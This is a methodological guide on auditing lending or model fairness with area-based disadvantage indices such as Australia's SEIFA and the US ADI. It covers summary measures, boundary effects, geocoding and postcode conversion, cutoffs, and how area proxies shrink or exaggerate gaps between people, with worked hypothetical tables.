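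England's housing ministry has long published both an average score and an average rank for each local authority. It uses the average rank to order authorities, not as a percentile. An authority with some very deprived areas and some comfortable ones tends to look more deprived by average score than by average rank, because the English scoring formula spreads out scores at the deprived end of the scale.

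### Measures that show the spread

A better approach is to calculate the share of a region's residents who live in the most disadvantaged small areas. This needs only the areas' ranking, so it also works for an index such as the ADI, which the Neighborhood Atlas publishes as percentiles. The auditor divides the number of residents in scored areas that are more disadvantaged than a chosen cutoff by the number of residents in all scored areas.

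For regions A and B, the various measures disagree:

| Measure | Region A | Region B | More disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted average score | 930 | 947 | A |
| Plain average score | 930 | 917 | B |
| Residents in areas scoring below 800 | 0% | 25% | B |
| Residents in areas scoring below 950 | 100% | 25% | A |
| Average score for the tenth of residents in the lowest-scoring areas | 930 | 700 | B |

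Suppose region A has moderate disadvantage everywhere and region B has severe disadvantage in one place. An auditor worried about people in the worst areas should choose a measure that ranks B as worse.

The share of residents below a cutoff can produce extreme results because an area one point above the cutoff counts for nothing. In *Measuring Socio Economic Status* (2012), the Commonwealth Grants Commission, which advises on how to divide tax revenue among Australia's states, considered using the share of people in the bottom fifth of areas. By that measure, the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) had 13% of the national average level of disadvantage and Tasmania had 165%. The commission called this an exaggeration and found that a measure using weighted SEIFA scores gave results more in line with other indicators.

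The English "extent" measure uses a gradual cutoff. It counts everyone who lives in the most deprived tenth of small areas nationally, and a shrinking fraction of those in the next two tenths, from 95% just outside the most deprived tenth to 5% at the thirtieth percentile. If 20% of an authority's residents live in the most deprived tenth and another 10% live around the twentieth percentile, its extent is about 25%.

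The ministry also publishes the proportion of each authority's small areas that are in the most deprived tenth nationally, and a measure called "local concentration", which is the average rank of the authority's most deprived small areas that together contain a tenth of its population. This measure would pick out region B, as does the last row of the table, which uses scores instead of ranks.

Radisich and Wise proposed the SA1-concentration score in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Socio-Economic Indexes For Areas* (2012). According to the Bureau's *Using and interpreting SEIFA* (2023), this score can identify disadvantaged SA1s within a larger area that is advantaged overall. For example, it could identify a poor housing estate in a wealthy council area.

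Auditors can often avoid a summary score. For each SA4, the ABS publishes the percentage of residents who live in SA1s within each band of scores, with most bands 25 points wide. The Bureau of Communications, Arts and Regional Research's *Understanding Regional Data* recommends such figures to show how varied a region is, and gives an example from northern Tasmania. On the IRSAD, the council area of Launceston looks more disadvantaged than its neighbour West Tamar, but it contains an SA1 in the most advantaged tenth of the country, a higher decile than any SA1 in West Tamar.

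None of these measures captures differences within a small area. The ACT's housing policy puts many disadvantaged households next to advantaged ones, and the territory's government has complained that SEIFA therefore badly underestimates disadvantage there (Kerr, 2021, *Measuring area level disadvantage in Australia*). This mixing may partly explain the commission's figure of 13%. If poor and comfortable households share SA1s, few SA1s will fall in the bottom fifth, even if many poor people live in the territory.

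### How boundaries change the result

Statistics about areas change with the size of the areas and the position of their boundaries, even if the people stay the same. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem.

The choice of regional boundaries can by itself create or remove a gap in refusal rates. Suppose four small areas form a square and each has 100 loan applicants. The two northern areas score 700, and the lender refuses 30% of their applicants. The two southern areas score 1,000, and the lender refuses 10%. If the boundary separates north from south, the two regions' refusal rates differ by 20 percentage points. If it separates east from west, both regions have an average score of 850 and a refusal rate of 20%, so there is no gap.

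The effect of size is easier to measure. The Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Placed-based approaches to addressing disadvantage* used the 2006 IRSD, whose small areas were 37,457 "collection districts" of about 220 households each. The institute counted how many of the most disadvantaged tenth of these districts were inside larger areas that also ranked in the most disadvantaged tenth of their kind, then did the same for the most disadvantaged 5% and 1%. The largest areas it tested, Statistical Local Areas (SLAs), were mostly based on council areas.

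| Larger unit | Number of units | Lowest 10% | Lowest 5% | Lowest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 8,267 | 57.7% | 49.7% | 32.8% |
| Postal areas | 2,478 | 41.0% | 37.4% | 38.9% |
| SLAs | 1,395 | 24.1% | 7.6% | 9.9% |

An analyst who looked only at the lowest tenth of SLAs would miss about three-quarters of the most disadvantaged districts, and one who used suburbs instead would still miss more than two in five. In major cities, none of the lowest 5% of districts were in the lowest 5% of SLAs.

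Among the lowest 1% of districts, 74% of those in very remote Australia were in similarly ranked postal areas, compared with 7% of those in major cities. Postal areas seem to perform well in the last column only because nearly half of these districts were in very remote Australia. The national average is therefore a poor guide for a bank whose customers mostly live in cities.

These figures may overstate the problem somewhat, because the institute compared tenths of areas rather than tenths of the population. Some of the most disadvantaged SLAs are remote communities with very few residents, so the lowest tenth of SLAs may have too few people to account for the lowest tenth of districts. PHIDU, an Australian public health research unit, avoided much of this difficulty in *Addressing entrenched disadvantage in particular locations*. It ranked the areas within each city and selected the lowest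 SLAs until they had about a tenth of the city's population. It then calculated what share of the people in the city's lowest tenth of districts lived in those SLAs.

| | Share of people in the lowest tenth of districts who live in the selected SLAs |
|---|---|
| Melbourne | 65.7% |
| Brisbane | 65.4% |
| Sydney | 50.6% |
| Perth | 42.8% |
| Canberra | 34.0% |
| New South Wales outside Sydney | 14.1% |
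| Queensland outside Brisbane | 8.8% |

PHIDU concludes that SLAs are a reliable guide to overall disadvantage in most capital cities. That may be true for planning health services, but an audit needs to put individual people in the right group. In Sydney, an audit by SLA would miss about half of the people in the lowest districts. The selected SLAs and the lowest districts each have about a tenth of the population, so about half of the people the audit classed as disadvantaged would live in less disadvantaged districts.

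Scores also lose detail when they are averaged over larger areas. *Using Geospatial Analysis to Inform Development of a Place-Based Integrated Care Initiative: The Healthy Homes and Neighbourhoods Experience* describes a programme that needed to find vulnerable families street by street. Its planners mapped the 2011 IRSD and found SA1s scoring below 500 that disappeared when they averaged the scores by suburb. In *Unpacking analyses relying on area-based data*, collection district scores ranged from 532 to 1,221, but postcode scores ranged only from 863 to 1,168.

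The main risk for an audit is that combining small areas into larger regions can weaken or hide a link between disadvantage and an outcome. PHIDU describes a study of hospital admissions in Perth by Glover and colleagues, who found a weaker link in postcodes and SLAs than in collection districts. In the United States, according to the online guide *Area Deprivation Indices*, Buckingham and colleagues (2024) found a strong association between the ADI and hospital readmission within 30 days when they used block groups, but none when they used larger areas. An auditor who finds no gap between regions therefore cannot rule out a gap between small areas. The Australian Institute of Family Studies cites work by Openshaw and Taylor in which regrouping the same data could reverse the direction of a relationship.

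Few lenders have enough applicants in one SA1 to calculate a refusal rate for it, and American survey figures for block groups are imprecise. But an auditor can look up scores at the smallest level and then pool people from many similar areas, which gives large groups without averaging away the differences between neighbouring areas.

### Postcodes and conversion tables

The formula for a regional average assumes that each small area is entirely inside one region. SA1s fit within SA2s and SA4s, but postcode boundaries cut across SA1s. For its 2021 postal-area scores, the ABS assigned SA1s to postal areas by "best fit". It advises caution with postal areas that have small populations, because the SA1s assigned to them may not match the people who live there. In 2006, it assigned each collection district that crossed a postcode boundary to the postcode where most of its residents lived.

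A conversion table, which statisticians also call a correspondence or concordance, lets the auditor split a small area instead. A population-based table lists the share of each small area's residents who live in each postcode. If w is that share, the postcode's score is

Σ (s × p × w) / Σ (p × w)

Suppose a postcode contains all of one SA1, with 300 residents and a score of 900, and part of another, with 400 residents and a score of 1,050. The postcode contains a quarter of the second SA1's residents but 80% of its land, most of which is a park.

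| Method | Residents counted from the second SA1 | Postcode score |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0 | 900 |
| Split by population | 100 | 937.5 |
| Split by land area | 320 | 977 |

The population-based split is the most accurate of the three, but it still assumes that people in the two parts of the SA1 are alike. If the SA1's only block of public housing is inside the postcode, 937.5 is too high.

The direction of the table also matters. Here, 25% of the SA1's residents live in the postcode, and 25% of the postcode's residents (100 / 400) come from the SA1, but these shares match only because the two areas have equal populations. Usually the shares differ, and an auditor who uses the wrong one will get the wrong weights.

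Some postcodes cover no area, such as those used only for post office boxes or for organisations that receive a lot of mail, and the ABS's postal areas leave them out. Applicants who gave one of these postcodes will have no score. The auditor should count them separately from people in unscored SA1s, because many of them could be scored using a home address.

Conversion tables also go out of date as boundaries change. When the ABS replaced collection districts with SA1s for the 2011 census, only 3,413 SA1s, or 6.49%, matched a single old district well enough for the ABS to compare their scores. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare describes an older table, linking localities to SLAs, that was updated every year. An auditor working with several years of loan applications may need more than one table, each matched to the postcodes in use when people applied and to the census edition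 of the index.

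## Assigning people to areas and setting the cut-off

An auditor with full addresses can skip the conversion tables and find each person's small area directly. Some people will still be put in the wrong group, because an address can lead to the wrong area or to none, and the area's score can be wrong. The auditor also has to decide how low an area must score to count as disadvantaged.

### From an address to an area

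Geocoding software turns an address into a point on a map, and the auditor then finds the small area that contains the point. The more exact method looks up the address in a list of known buildings. The other method estimates the position from the house number. *Geocoding Error, Spatial Uncertainty, and Implications for Exposure Assessment and Environmental Epidemiology* calls this a "street segment" locator. If a block runs from number 2 to number 100, the software puts number 50 about halfway along. Small-area boundaries often follow streets, so a point on the wrong side of the road can put a household in the wrong area.

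When the software cannot find the exact address, the auditor can fall back on a larger area. *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (CFPB, 2014) describes how the US consumer finance regulator does this. The regulator uses block group figures for an exact street address, uses ZIP code figures for a street name or ZIP code, and drops anything vaguer. It matched all but 66 of 216,798 mortgage applications to at least a ZIP code. Because that total includes applications matched only to a ZIP code, an audit should report how many people it placed at each level.

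In Australia, a postcode, suburb and state together can identify an SA2, according to AIHW's *Socio-Economic Indexes for Areas (SEIFA) (2021 Census, ASGS Edition 3) cluster* (2023), a national data standard. If a record has only a region code, the auditor needs a score for the whole region. For an SA4, this means averaging the scores of smaller areas.

Mixing geographic levels can move people out of the disadvantaged group. In *Unpacking analyses relying on area-based data*, the lowest postcode score was 863, so with a cutoff of 850, nobody placed by postcode alone could have counted as disadvantaged. The problem could affect many people. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Guideline-Concordant Care and Clinical Outcomes*, a study of colon cancer patients, filled in about 26% of its index values with the median for the patient's ZIP code.

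When a person's record gives only a postcode, it is better to use the share of the postcode's residents who live in disadvantaged small areas. If that share is 30%, the person counts as 0.3 of a person in the disadvantaged group and 0.7 in the other. The CFPB uses its race probabilities in a similar way. Counting only people with at least an 80% chance of being Hispanic would have given 8,314 Hispanic applicants in its mortgage sample, but 11,073 had reported being Hispanic.

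### People without an area

Recent American health studies have located more than 90% of the people or visits they covered. *Geographic disparities in physical and mental health comorbidities and socioeconomic status* could not geocode about 6.1% of people in Utah on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. *Association of social determinants of health and physical functioning* had usable addresses for 518 of 555 breast cancer survivors. *Increased Density of Mobile Health Unit Encounters*, a study of mobile clinics in the Detroit area, located 98% of 14,486 visits after staff corrected 507 addresses with errors such as "Detriot".

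An older study, *Geographic bias related to geocoding in epidemiologic studies*, geocoded the addresses of only 74% of 35,666 prostate cancer patients in Virginia. It matched 94% of street addresses but no post-office boxes or rural routes, which together made up 73% of the failures. The failure rate was almost the same for African American patients (26.6%) as for white patients (26.0%), so a check by race alone would not have revealed that everyone with a rural-route address was missing.

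Rural addresses that do match are located less precisely. *Geocoding rural addresses in a community contaminated by PFOA* cites tests by Ward and colleagues in which two geocoding methods placed 56% and 28% of rural addresses within 100 metres of the house, compared with 81% and 84% in towns. This matters less for a disadvantage index than for a study of pesticide drift, because rural small areas cover a lot of land and an error of a few hundred metres usually leaves the address in the right one.

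People with no fixed address are harder to assign to an area. The Australian census gives them a special SA1 code that has no location and no IRSD score. *Community Resilience Estimates and HIV Health Outcomes* excluded patients with post-office boxes but kept homeless patients who gave a shelter's address, though a shelter may be in a wealthy area. In *Change in address in electronic health records*, the Chicago neighbourhood where patients changed address most often was River North, a downtown district with high housing costs and relatively high homelessness. An auditor should report homeless people as a separate group where the records identify them.

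Other people have a usable address but live in an area without a score. The ADI gives some block groups a code instead of a rank because they have few residents, many people in institutions or poor data, and *Association between PM2.5 air pollution and social deprivation in Western Pennsylvania* excluded these block groups. The corrected version of the ADI excludes only areas with no residents, so it can assign scores to more people, but its scores for the extra areas may be unreliable.

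The geocoder's street file may not include new housing yet. Even if it does, the area's score may be based on the people who lived there before the housing was built.

### Testing whether the losses matter

The auditor should compare people who have not been assigned to an area with everyone else on the outcome the audit measures. For example, a hypothetical lender has 10,000 applicants.

| | Applicants | Refused | Refusal rate |
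|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged areas | 2,350 | 705 | 30% |
| Other areas | 7,050 | 1,410 | 20% |
| No area found | 600 | 240 | 40% |

The measured gap is 10 points, but the lender refuses the 600 unplaced applicants more often than those in either group. The gap would be 12 points if all 600 lived in disadvantaged areas and about 8 if they all lived elsewhere.

The extreme cases are much further apart. If the 240 refused applicants all came from disadvantaged areas and the 360 approved ones all came from elsewhere, the gap would be 945 / 2,590 − 1,410 / 7,410, or 17.5 points. The reverse gives 3.4 points. Neither extreme is likely, but they show how much losing 6% of applicants could matter. Postcodes can narrow the range, since most unplaced applicants will have one.

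The Utah study found that complex medical needs were equally common among people with and without a geocoded address. In the Detroit study, geocoding failed for 2% of visits by Black patients and 3% of visits by others, and the failure rate did not vary significantly with age or sex. An audit needs to compare failure rates across both personal characteristics and model outcomes, because rates that are even across races can still be uneven across outcomes.

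### Which address and which edition

The right address is the one the person had when the model made its prediction. Organisations often keep only the latest address, and the colon cancer study used each patient's most recent billing address. If borrowers who default then move somewhere cheaper, a lending audit based on current addresses would overstate how concentrated defaults were in disadvantaged areas when the lender approved the loans.

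If someone has just moved, their new area may reflect little of the circumstances that shaped their credit history. AIHW defines usual residence as the place where a person has lived or intends to live for at least six months, or their main residence. For people with neither, it is wherever they are staying.

The edition of the index should also match the date of the decision. An edition's label can be misleading, because the "2022" ADI uses survey answers from 2018 to 2022, as *Parental Adverse Childhood Experiences and Health Care Use Among Children* notes, and so describes conditions around 2020 on average. *The impact of community‐based childhood obesity prevention interventions in Australia* pooled trials from an 18-year period and gave each one the index from the nearest census. *Higher neighborhood deprivation is associated with accelerated disease progression* instead chose the 2020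 ADI because it had the fewest missing values for its patients. That keeps more people in the study, but it is a weaker reason for choosing an edition than a matching date.

### Sampling error in the index

Australia's census aims to count everyone, so the IRSD has no sampling error. The American indices rely on a survey, so a different sample of households would have given each area a somewhat different rank.

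Boscoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating uncertainty in a socioeconomic index derived from the American community survey*, estimated the uncertainty in tract ranks on the Yost index, which cancer researchers use to rank census tracts from 1 (most affluent) to 100 (most deprived). They recalculated the index with each of the 80 reweighted versions of the survey results that the Census Bureau publishes. The average margin of error, at 90% confidence, was about 8 percentiles either way. Ranks were most precise at the ends of the scale and least precise near the middle, where many tracts are alike.

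With a margin of 8 points, a tract ranked at the 76th percentile could belong anywhere from the 68th to the 84th. About one tract in six lies within 8 points of a cutoff at the 75th percentile, so sampling error could put many people in the wrong group, though it would rarely cause a very poor tract to be mistaken for a rich one.

One exception was a tract near Savannah, Georgia, whose plausible ranks ran from 2 to 100. About half of it was poor and half was a new upscale development, so the median household in the sample could come from either. Fewer than 50 of the 72,793 tracts had margins above 30 points, but an auditor whose customers include many buyers of new homes should look for such tracts.

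Saba and Ash (2026), in *Quantifying uncertainty due to sampling error in a social vulnerability index*, simulated the SVI 10,000 times for 17,113 tracts in the south-eastern United States, varying each input according to its margin of error. Only 68% of the tracts in the published top fifth were also most likely to be in the top fifth in the simulations. The figure was 58% for the top tenth and about 40% for the three middle fifths. Rural tracts were less stable than urban ones.

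These figures are hard to reconcile with the 0.99 correlation they also report between the published index and the average simulated one. Two measures that closely correlated would normally agree on about nine in ten of the tracts in the top fifth, so the 68% may understate the SVI's stability. But Boscoe and colleagues also found that the middle of the ranking is the least reliable part.

### Quarters of areas and quarters of people

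"The most disadvantaged quarter" can mean a quarter of the areas or a quarter of the people. The difference is small for areas with similar populations, such as SA1s, but can be very large for regions. Here are eight invented regions, in order of disadvantage.

| Region | Residents | Running share of all residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most disadvantaged) | 40,000 | 2% |
| 2 | 60,000 | 5% |
| 3 | 150,000 | 12.5% |
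| 4 | 250,000 | 25% |
| 5 | 300,000 | 40% |
| 6 | 350,000 | 57.5% |
| 7 | 400,000 | 77.5% |
| 8 (least disadvantaged) | 450,000 | 100% |

The most disadvantaged quarter of the regions is regions 1 and 2, which hold only 5% of the residents, whereas the most disadvantaged quarter of the residents live in regions 1 to 4. An auditor who used only regions 1 and 2 but described the group as "the most disadvantaged quarter of Australians" would be badly wrong, and might also have too few applicants to measure anything.

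The Australian Bureau of Statistics publishes deciles of areas because it finds them easier to interpret, but also offers population-based deciles through TableBuilder. *Patient characteristics associated with hospitalisations for ambulatory care sensitive conditions in Victoria* sorted the state's 79 council areas into five groups with roughly equal populations. For an audit of people, groups with equal populations are usually better.

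Some researchers set the cutoffs from their own sample instead. The colon cancer study used an algorithm to find natural breaks in its patients' Yost scores. It classed any score above 52 as "low" socioeconomic status, a range that covers nearly half of the country's tracts. Cutoffs set this way depend on each lender's customers, so two lenders that use them cannot compare their results.

### National and local ranks

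An auditor can rank areas against the whole country or only against others in the same state or city. The ABS publishes both national and state ranks from the same scores. *Neighbourhood socioeconomic disadvantage and body size in Australia's capital cities* ranked SA1s within each capital.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two states. It refuses 30% of applicants in state A and 10% in state B, regardless of suburb. A national ranking places 400 of A's applicants and 100 of B's in disadvantaged areas. The lender refuses 130 of these 500 people (26%) and 270 of the other 1,500 (18%), an 8-point gap. If the auditor instead classes as disadvantaged the fifth of applicants in each state who live in its lowest-ranked areas, the refusal rate is 20% in both groups and the gap disappears.

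Both answers are correct. People in nationally disadvantaged areas are refused more often, but only because more of them live in state A. The auditor can show this by keeping the national cutoff and calculating the gap separately for each state. That is usually better than using local ranks, which would count a fairly comfortable suburb as disadvantaged if the rest of its state were rich.

*Clinical and social determinants of health features of SARS-CoV-2 infection* used state ADI ranks partly because they correlated at 0.93 with national ranks in Massachusetts and New York. But even with a high correlation, the two rankings can put different people on the disadvantaged side of a cutoff.

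Local ranks also do not fix the ADI's scaling problem. Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026), in *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, compared the published ADI with a corrected version and found that, in New York State, the published index understated the deprivation of urban tracts relative to rural ones by about 24 points. Ranking New York's tracts only against each other would not correct that error.

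### Two groups or several

Splitting people into two groups gives the auditor a single gap to report between them and keeps the groups as large as possible, but the size of the gap depends on where the cutoff is set.

| | Lender E | Lender F |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, most disadvantaged fifth | 30% | 24% |
| Second fifth | 18% | 21% |
| Third fifth | 16% | 18% |
| Fourth fifth | 15% | 15% |
| Least disadvantaged fifth | 15% | 12% |
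| Gap, lowest fifth against the rest | 14 points | 7.5 points |
| Gap, lowest two fifths against the rest | 8.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Gap, lowest three fifths against the rest | 6.3 points | 7.5 points |

Lender E looks nearly twice as bad as lender F with the first cutoff and slightly better with the last. The five refusal rates show that lender E's problem is confined to the most disadvantaged areas, while lender F's refusals rise steadily with disadvantage. Coston and colleagues used a single cutoff at a quartile of regions, which is simple to report but cannot distinguish these patterns.

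An auditor with enough data should therefore publish the rates by band as well as the main gap. The bands need not be equal. The childhood obesity study, for example, put four deciles in its top band because it had fewer children in those deciles. A continuous analysis, which relates refusals to each area's percentile, needs no cut-offs. But a straight line would fit lender F perfectly and lender E poorly, so the auditor should plot the rates first.

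### A routine for checking the cutoff

An auditor who tries several cutoffs and reports only one can make a gap look large or small. The protection is to settle these steps before anyone sees the results:

1. Write down the main cutoff and the reason for it, such as "the most disadvantaged fifth of residents nationally, because government programmes use it". Record the index edition, the date of the addresses and the treatment of people without an area.
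2. Count the people on each side without looking at their outcomes. If one group is too small, change the cutoff now.
3. Name one stricter and one looser cutoff, such as the lowest tenth and the lowest three-tenths.
4. Plan a run that leaves out areas whose margin of error crosses the cutoff. For the Yost index, Boscoe, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Yost Index with 90% confidence intervals*, provide the limits for every scored tract. For the IRSD, leave out a fixed band on either side, such as five percentiles.
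5. Decide what would count as a stable finding, such as a gap of at least 3 points in the same direction at all three cutoffs.
6. Report every gap, with the main one first.

The fourth step, leaving out the areas near the cut-off, makes the two groups less alike, so the gap will often grow even if the index has no errors. A gap that shrinks or changes direction is more informative, because it means the original result came largely from areas with similar index scores.

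## Measuring how far area groups misstate disparities between people

Nearly every area contains a mixture of households, so an auditor who uses areas to identify disadvantaged people can put many people in the wrong group, even with correctly placed addresses and a sensible cutoff. A census records both people's own circumstances and where they live, so a statistical agency can count these errors. The Australian counts suggest that a 10-point gap between disadvantaged people and everyone else could shrink to 2 or 3 points, or disappear, when measured between areas.

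### How many people end up in the wrong group

Wise and Mathews (2011), of the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), made the most detailed count in *Getting a Handle on Individual Diversity Within Areas*. They gave a disadvantage score to each of 13.2 million people aged 15 to 64 in the 2006 census. They took 20 of the variables that the ABS had considered for that year's IRSD and turned each into a yes-or-no fact about a person, such as whether the person's home had a car. They then used principal component analysis, the method behind the IRSD, to select eight: public or community housing, low rent, no internet at home, no car, Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander origin, no qualification after school, leaving school before Year 12, and low income.

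About 30% of people had none of the eight and tied for the best score, so Wise and Mathews could not divide the population into tenths. They used four groups instead, the most disadvantaged of which contained 19.4% of people. The table shows who lived in three of the ten IRSD deciles.

| Area decile | Most disadvantaged fifth of people | Next fifth | Better-off 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most disadvantaged) | 45% | 19% | 36% |
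| 5 | 20% | 22% | 58% |
| 10 (least disadvantaged) | 5% | 13% | 82% |

The area score carries information about individual disadvantage, since people in the lowest decile of areas were nearly nine times as likely to be in the most disadvantaged fifth of individuals as people in the highest decile. But more than a third of the residents of Australia's most disadvantaged areas belonged to the better-off 60% of individuals.

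These figures may make the IRSD look better than it is. The personal index and the area index share many variables, and each person's answers count towards their own area's score. Housing also dominates the personal index, with loadings of −0.75 for public or community housing and −0.72 for low rent, against −0.32 for low income. Public housing is often grouped in estates, so a personal measure based mainly on income would probably match the area index less well. Wise and Mathews cite studies of secondary students that found correlations of only 0.36 to 0.45 between personal and area scores.

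However, the areas were the old collection districts, and Wise and Mathews expected the SA1s that replaced them to separate rich from poor somewhat better. They also stress that they had not validated the personal index and that it leaves out children and people over 64.

### How the errors shrink a gap

Suppose an auditor uses everyone in the two lowest area deciles as a stand-in for the most disadvantaged fifth of people. The census counts, in thousands, are as follows.

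| | Most disadvantaged fifth | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lowest area deciles | 887.7 | 1,436.0 | 2,323.7 |
| Other areas | 1,660.2 | 9,172.3 | 10,832.5 |
| Total | 2,547.9 | 10,608.3 | 13,156.2 |

The area group contains only 35% of the people the auditor is looking for (887.7 / 2,547.9). These people make up 38.2% of the area group and 15.3% of the population outside it.

A hypothetical lender whose applicants resemble these people refuses 25% of disadvantaged applicants and 15% of the rest, wherever they live. Its refusal rate is 0.382 × 25% + 0.618 × 15%, or 18.8%, in the two lowest deciles and 0.153 × 25% + 0.847 × 15%, or 16.5%, elsewhere. Comparing areas therefore shows a gap of 2.3 percentage points, although the gap between disadvantaged applicants and the rest is 10.

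The general rule is

area gap = personal gap × (p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ is the disadvantaged share of the area group and p₀ is the disadvantaged share of everyone else. Here p₁ − p₀ is 0.229, so the audit shows less than a quarter of the personal gap. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation.

The rule holds exactly if the area has no effect of its own, meaning that disadvantaged people have the same average refusal rate in both area groups, and so do people who are not disadvantaged. The first lender in the opening example met this condition. Its 50-point gap between poor applicants and the rest, multiplied by 0.40 − 0.10, gave the 15-point gap between areas.

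Moving the cutoff changes the amount of shrinkage, but not by much.

| Area group | Share of the most disadvantaged fifth it contains | p₁ | p₀ | A 10-point gap shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest decile | 20% | 45% | 17% | 2.8 points |
| Lowest two | 35% | 38% | 15% | 2.3 points |
| Lowest three | 48% | 34% | 14% | 2.0 points |
| Lowest five | 69% | 29% | 11% | 1.8 points |

A strict cutoff preserves more of the gap but leaves out most of the disadvantaged people. Comparing the lowest decile with the highest would preserve 4 points of the 10-point gap but would drop about 80% of the applicants.

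The same rule works for average predictions. For error rates, the auditor must calculate p₁ and p₀ among people with the same true outcome, because disadvantaged people may be rarer among those who would repay and more common among those who would default. If 80% of disadvantaged applicants and 90% of others would repay, whatever their area, disadvantaged people make up 35% of those who would repay in the two lowest deciles and 14% elsewhere. A 10-point gap in wrongful refusals between disadvantaged people and others shrinks to 2.2 points between the two area groups. Among people who would default, the shares are 55% and 27%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 5.7 points. The condition about areas must also hold separately within each outcome. A lender could meet it for refusals overall and still wrongly refuse people who would repay more often in one kind of area.

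### How an area effect can reverse a gap

Lenders' models may well respond to factors that vary by area. Suppose this lender takes living costs into account, and rents are lower in disadvantaged areas. Its refusal rate in those areas then falls by 3 percentage points for each personal group, from 25% to 22% for disadvantaged applicants and from 15% to 12% for the rest. The overall refusal rate in the two lowest deciles falls to 15.8%, while the rate elsewhere stays at 16.5%.

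The gap between areas is now −0.7 points, so an auditor would correctly report that the lender refuses people from disadvantaged areas slightly less often than people from other areas. But the lender still refuses disadvantaged people far more often than their neighbours, so this result is not good news for them.

Two formulas cover all such cases. Let d be the difference between disadvantaged people and others in the same kind of area, and let e be the difference between the two kinds of area for people in the same personal group. If d is the same in both kinds of area, then

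area gap = d × (p₁ − p₀) + e

personal gap = d + e × (s − f)

where s is the share of disadvantaged people who live in the area group (34.8% here) and f is the share of other people who live there (13.5%).

| Difference between neighbours (d) | Area effect (e) | Gap between areas | Gap between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| 10 | −3 | −0.7 | 9.4 |
| 10 | +3 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| 0 | +10 | 10.0 | 2.1 |

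In the last row, the lender treats neighbours alike but penalises the area, and the audit by area overstates the personal gap almost fivefold. A crude proxy is certain to understate a gap only when there is no area effect. Auditors sometimes assume that it always understates the gap, and so take any gap they find to be an underestimate.

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) use an example to show how inferring race from neighbourhood can exaggerate a disparity. Of 100 people from an advantaged group, 70 live in a rich neighbourhood and 30 in a poor one, while the numbers are reversed for a disadvantaged group. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true gap in approval rates between the groups is 40 percentage points, but an auditor who assigns everyone in each neighbourhood to its majority group measures a gap of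 100.

In another version of the example, the lender approves the disadvantaged group 10 points more often than their neighbours in both places, but still approves far more people in the rich neighbourhood. The true overall gap between the groups is 10 points, but an audit by neighbourhood would report a gap of 46 points, more than four times as large.

### Evidence from young Australians

A study of university entry shows how large the area effect can be. In *Measuring the socioeconomic status of Australian youth*, Lim and Gemici (2011) used a survey that follows people from age 15 to 25. They measured the socioeconomic status of more than 10,000 participants using 15 facts about each one, including their parents' education and jobs and whether the home had a desk, works of art or a dishwasher. They then compared the fifth each person fell into on this measure with the fifth their postcode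 fell into on another SEIFA index, which covers education and occupation.

Only 26% of the young people were in the same fifth on both measures. Another 35% were one fifth away, and almost 40% were two or more away. If the two rankings were unrelated, the figures would be 20%, 32% and 48%, so the postcode score did only somewhat better than chance. Part of the reason is that postcodes are much larger than SA1s. Adding the parents' education and occupation to the score raised the share in the same fifth to only 31%.

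Grouping people by postcode instead of by the personal measure hardly changed the gap in university entry, even though so much misclassification should have shrunk it drastically. By age 19, 55% of the top fifth on the personal measure had entered university, compared with 20% of the bottom fifth, a gap of 34.9 points. The gap between the top and bottom fifths of postcodes was 33.8 points.

Lim and Gemici conclude that SEIFA is satisfactory for describing overall relationships, though not for classifying individuals. The first part of that conclusion is too generous. Their participation rates and classification table imply that the gap between SEIFA groups would be only about 9 points if postcodes had no effect of their own. The other 25 points must come from the postcodes themselves, perhaps through schools or the distance to a campus, or from family circumstances that the personal measure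 misses. Family income is an obvious candidate because the survey did not cover it. The SEIFA gap is close to the gap on the personal measure only because misclassification narrowed it about as much as these other influences widened it. An auditor can't assume that the two errors will also cancel in a credit model.

The personal and postcode measures agreed less closely after Lim and Gemici adjusted for school results and several other characteristics. The adjusted gap in the predicted chance of going to university was 34.0 percentage points by personal status and 27.6 by postcode.

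Dockery, Seymour and Koshy (2015), in *Promoting low socio-economic participation in higher education*, used a different national survey and also found that area measures misclassify individuals' chances of going to university. They warn that university policies based on such measures could have perverse results.

### Canberra and the Northern Territory

National figures don't show the large differences between places. Wise and Mathews report that in the Northern Territory, half of the people in the most disadvantaged fifth lived in areas in the lowest decile, while in the Australian Capital Territory, well over half of the people in that fifth lived in areas above the sixth decile.

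*Two tales of a city* (2014) examined the same 2006 scores for Canberra more closely. Between 65% and 95% of the territory's disadvantaged people lived in areas ranked as advantaged, depending on the index and the size of the areas. *Disadvantage in the Australian Capital Territory* attributes much of this to the territory's mixed housing policy. An auditor who applied a national IRSD cutoff to a Canberra lender would count most disadvantaged applicants as advantaged and have few people left in the disadvantaged group.

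### The household index

Newer figures come from the Index of Household Advantage and Disadvantage, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) released in February 2025 using 2021 census data. The bureau's *Index of Household Advantage and Disadvantage methodology* (2025) lists the index's 20 variables, of which 12 indicate disadvantage and eight indicate advantage. Everyone in a household gets the same score, on the assumption that they share their resources. The ABS acknowledges that this assumption may be wrong for lodgers and people in shared houses.

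The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Insights on advantaged and disadvantaged households with children* (2026) ranks SA1s by the IRSAD rather than the IRSD. It reports that about 42% of the most disadvantaged quarter of households lived in the most disadvantaged quarter of SA1s, and 13% lived in the most advantaged quarter. If each quarter of areas holds about a quarter of households, then disadvantaged households make up 42% of the lowest quarter of areas and about 19% of the rest. The difference is 0.23, so a 10-point gap between disadvantaged and other households would again shrink to about 2.3 points when measured between areas. The close match with Wise and Mathews's result is partly luck, because the census year, indexes and areas all differ, but it suggests that their result was not specific to 2006 or to collection districts.

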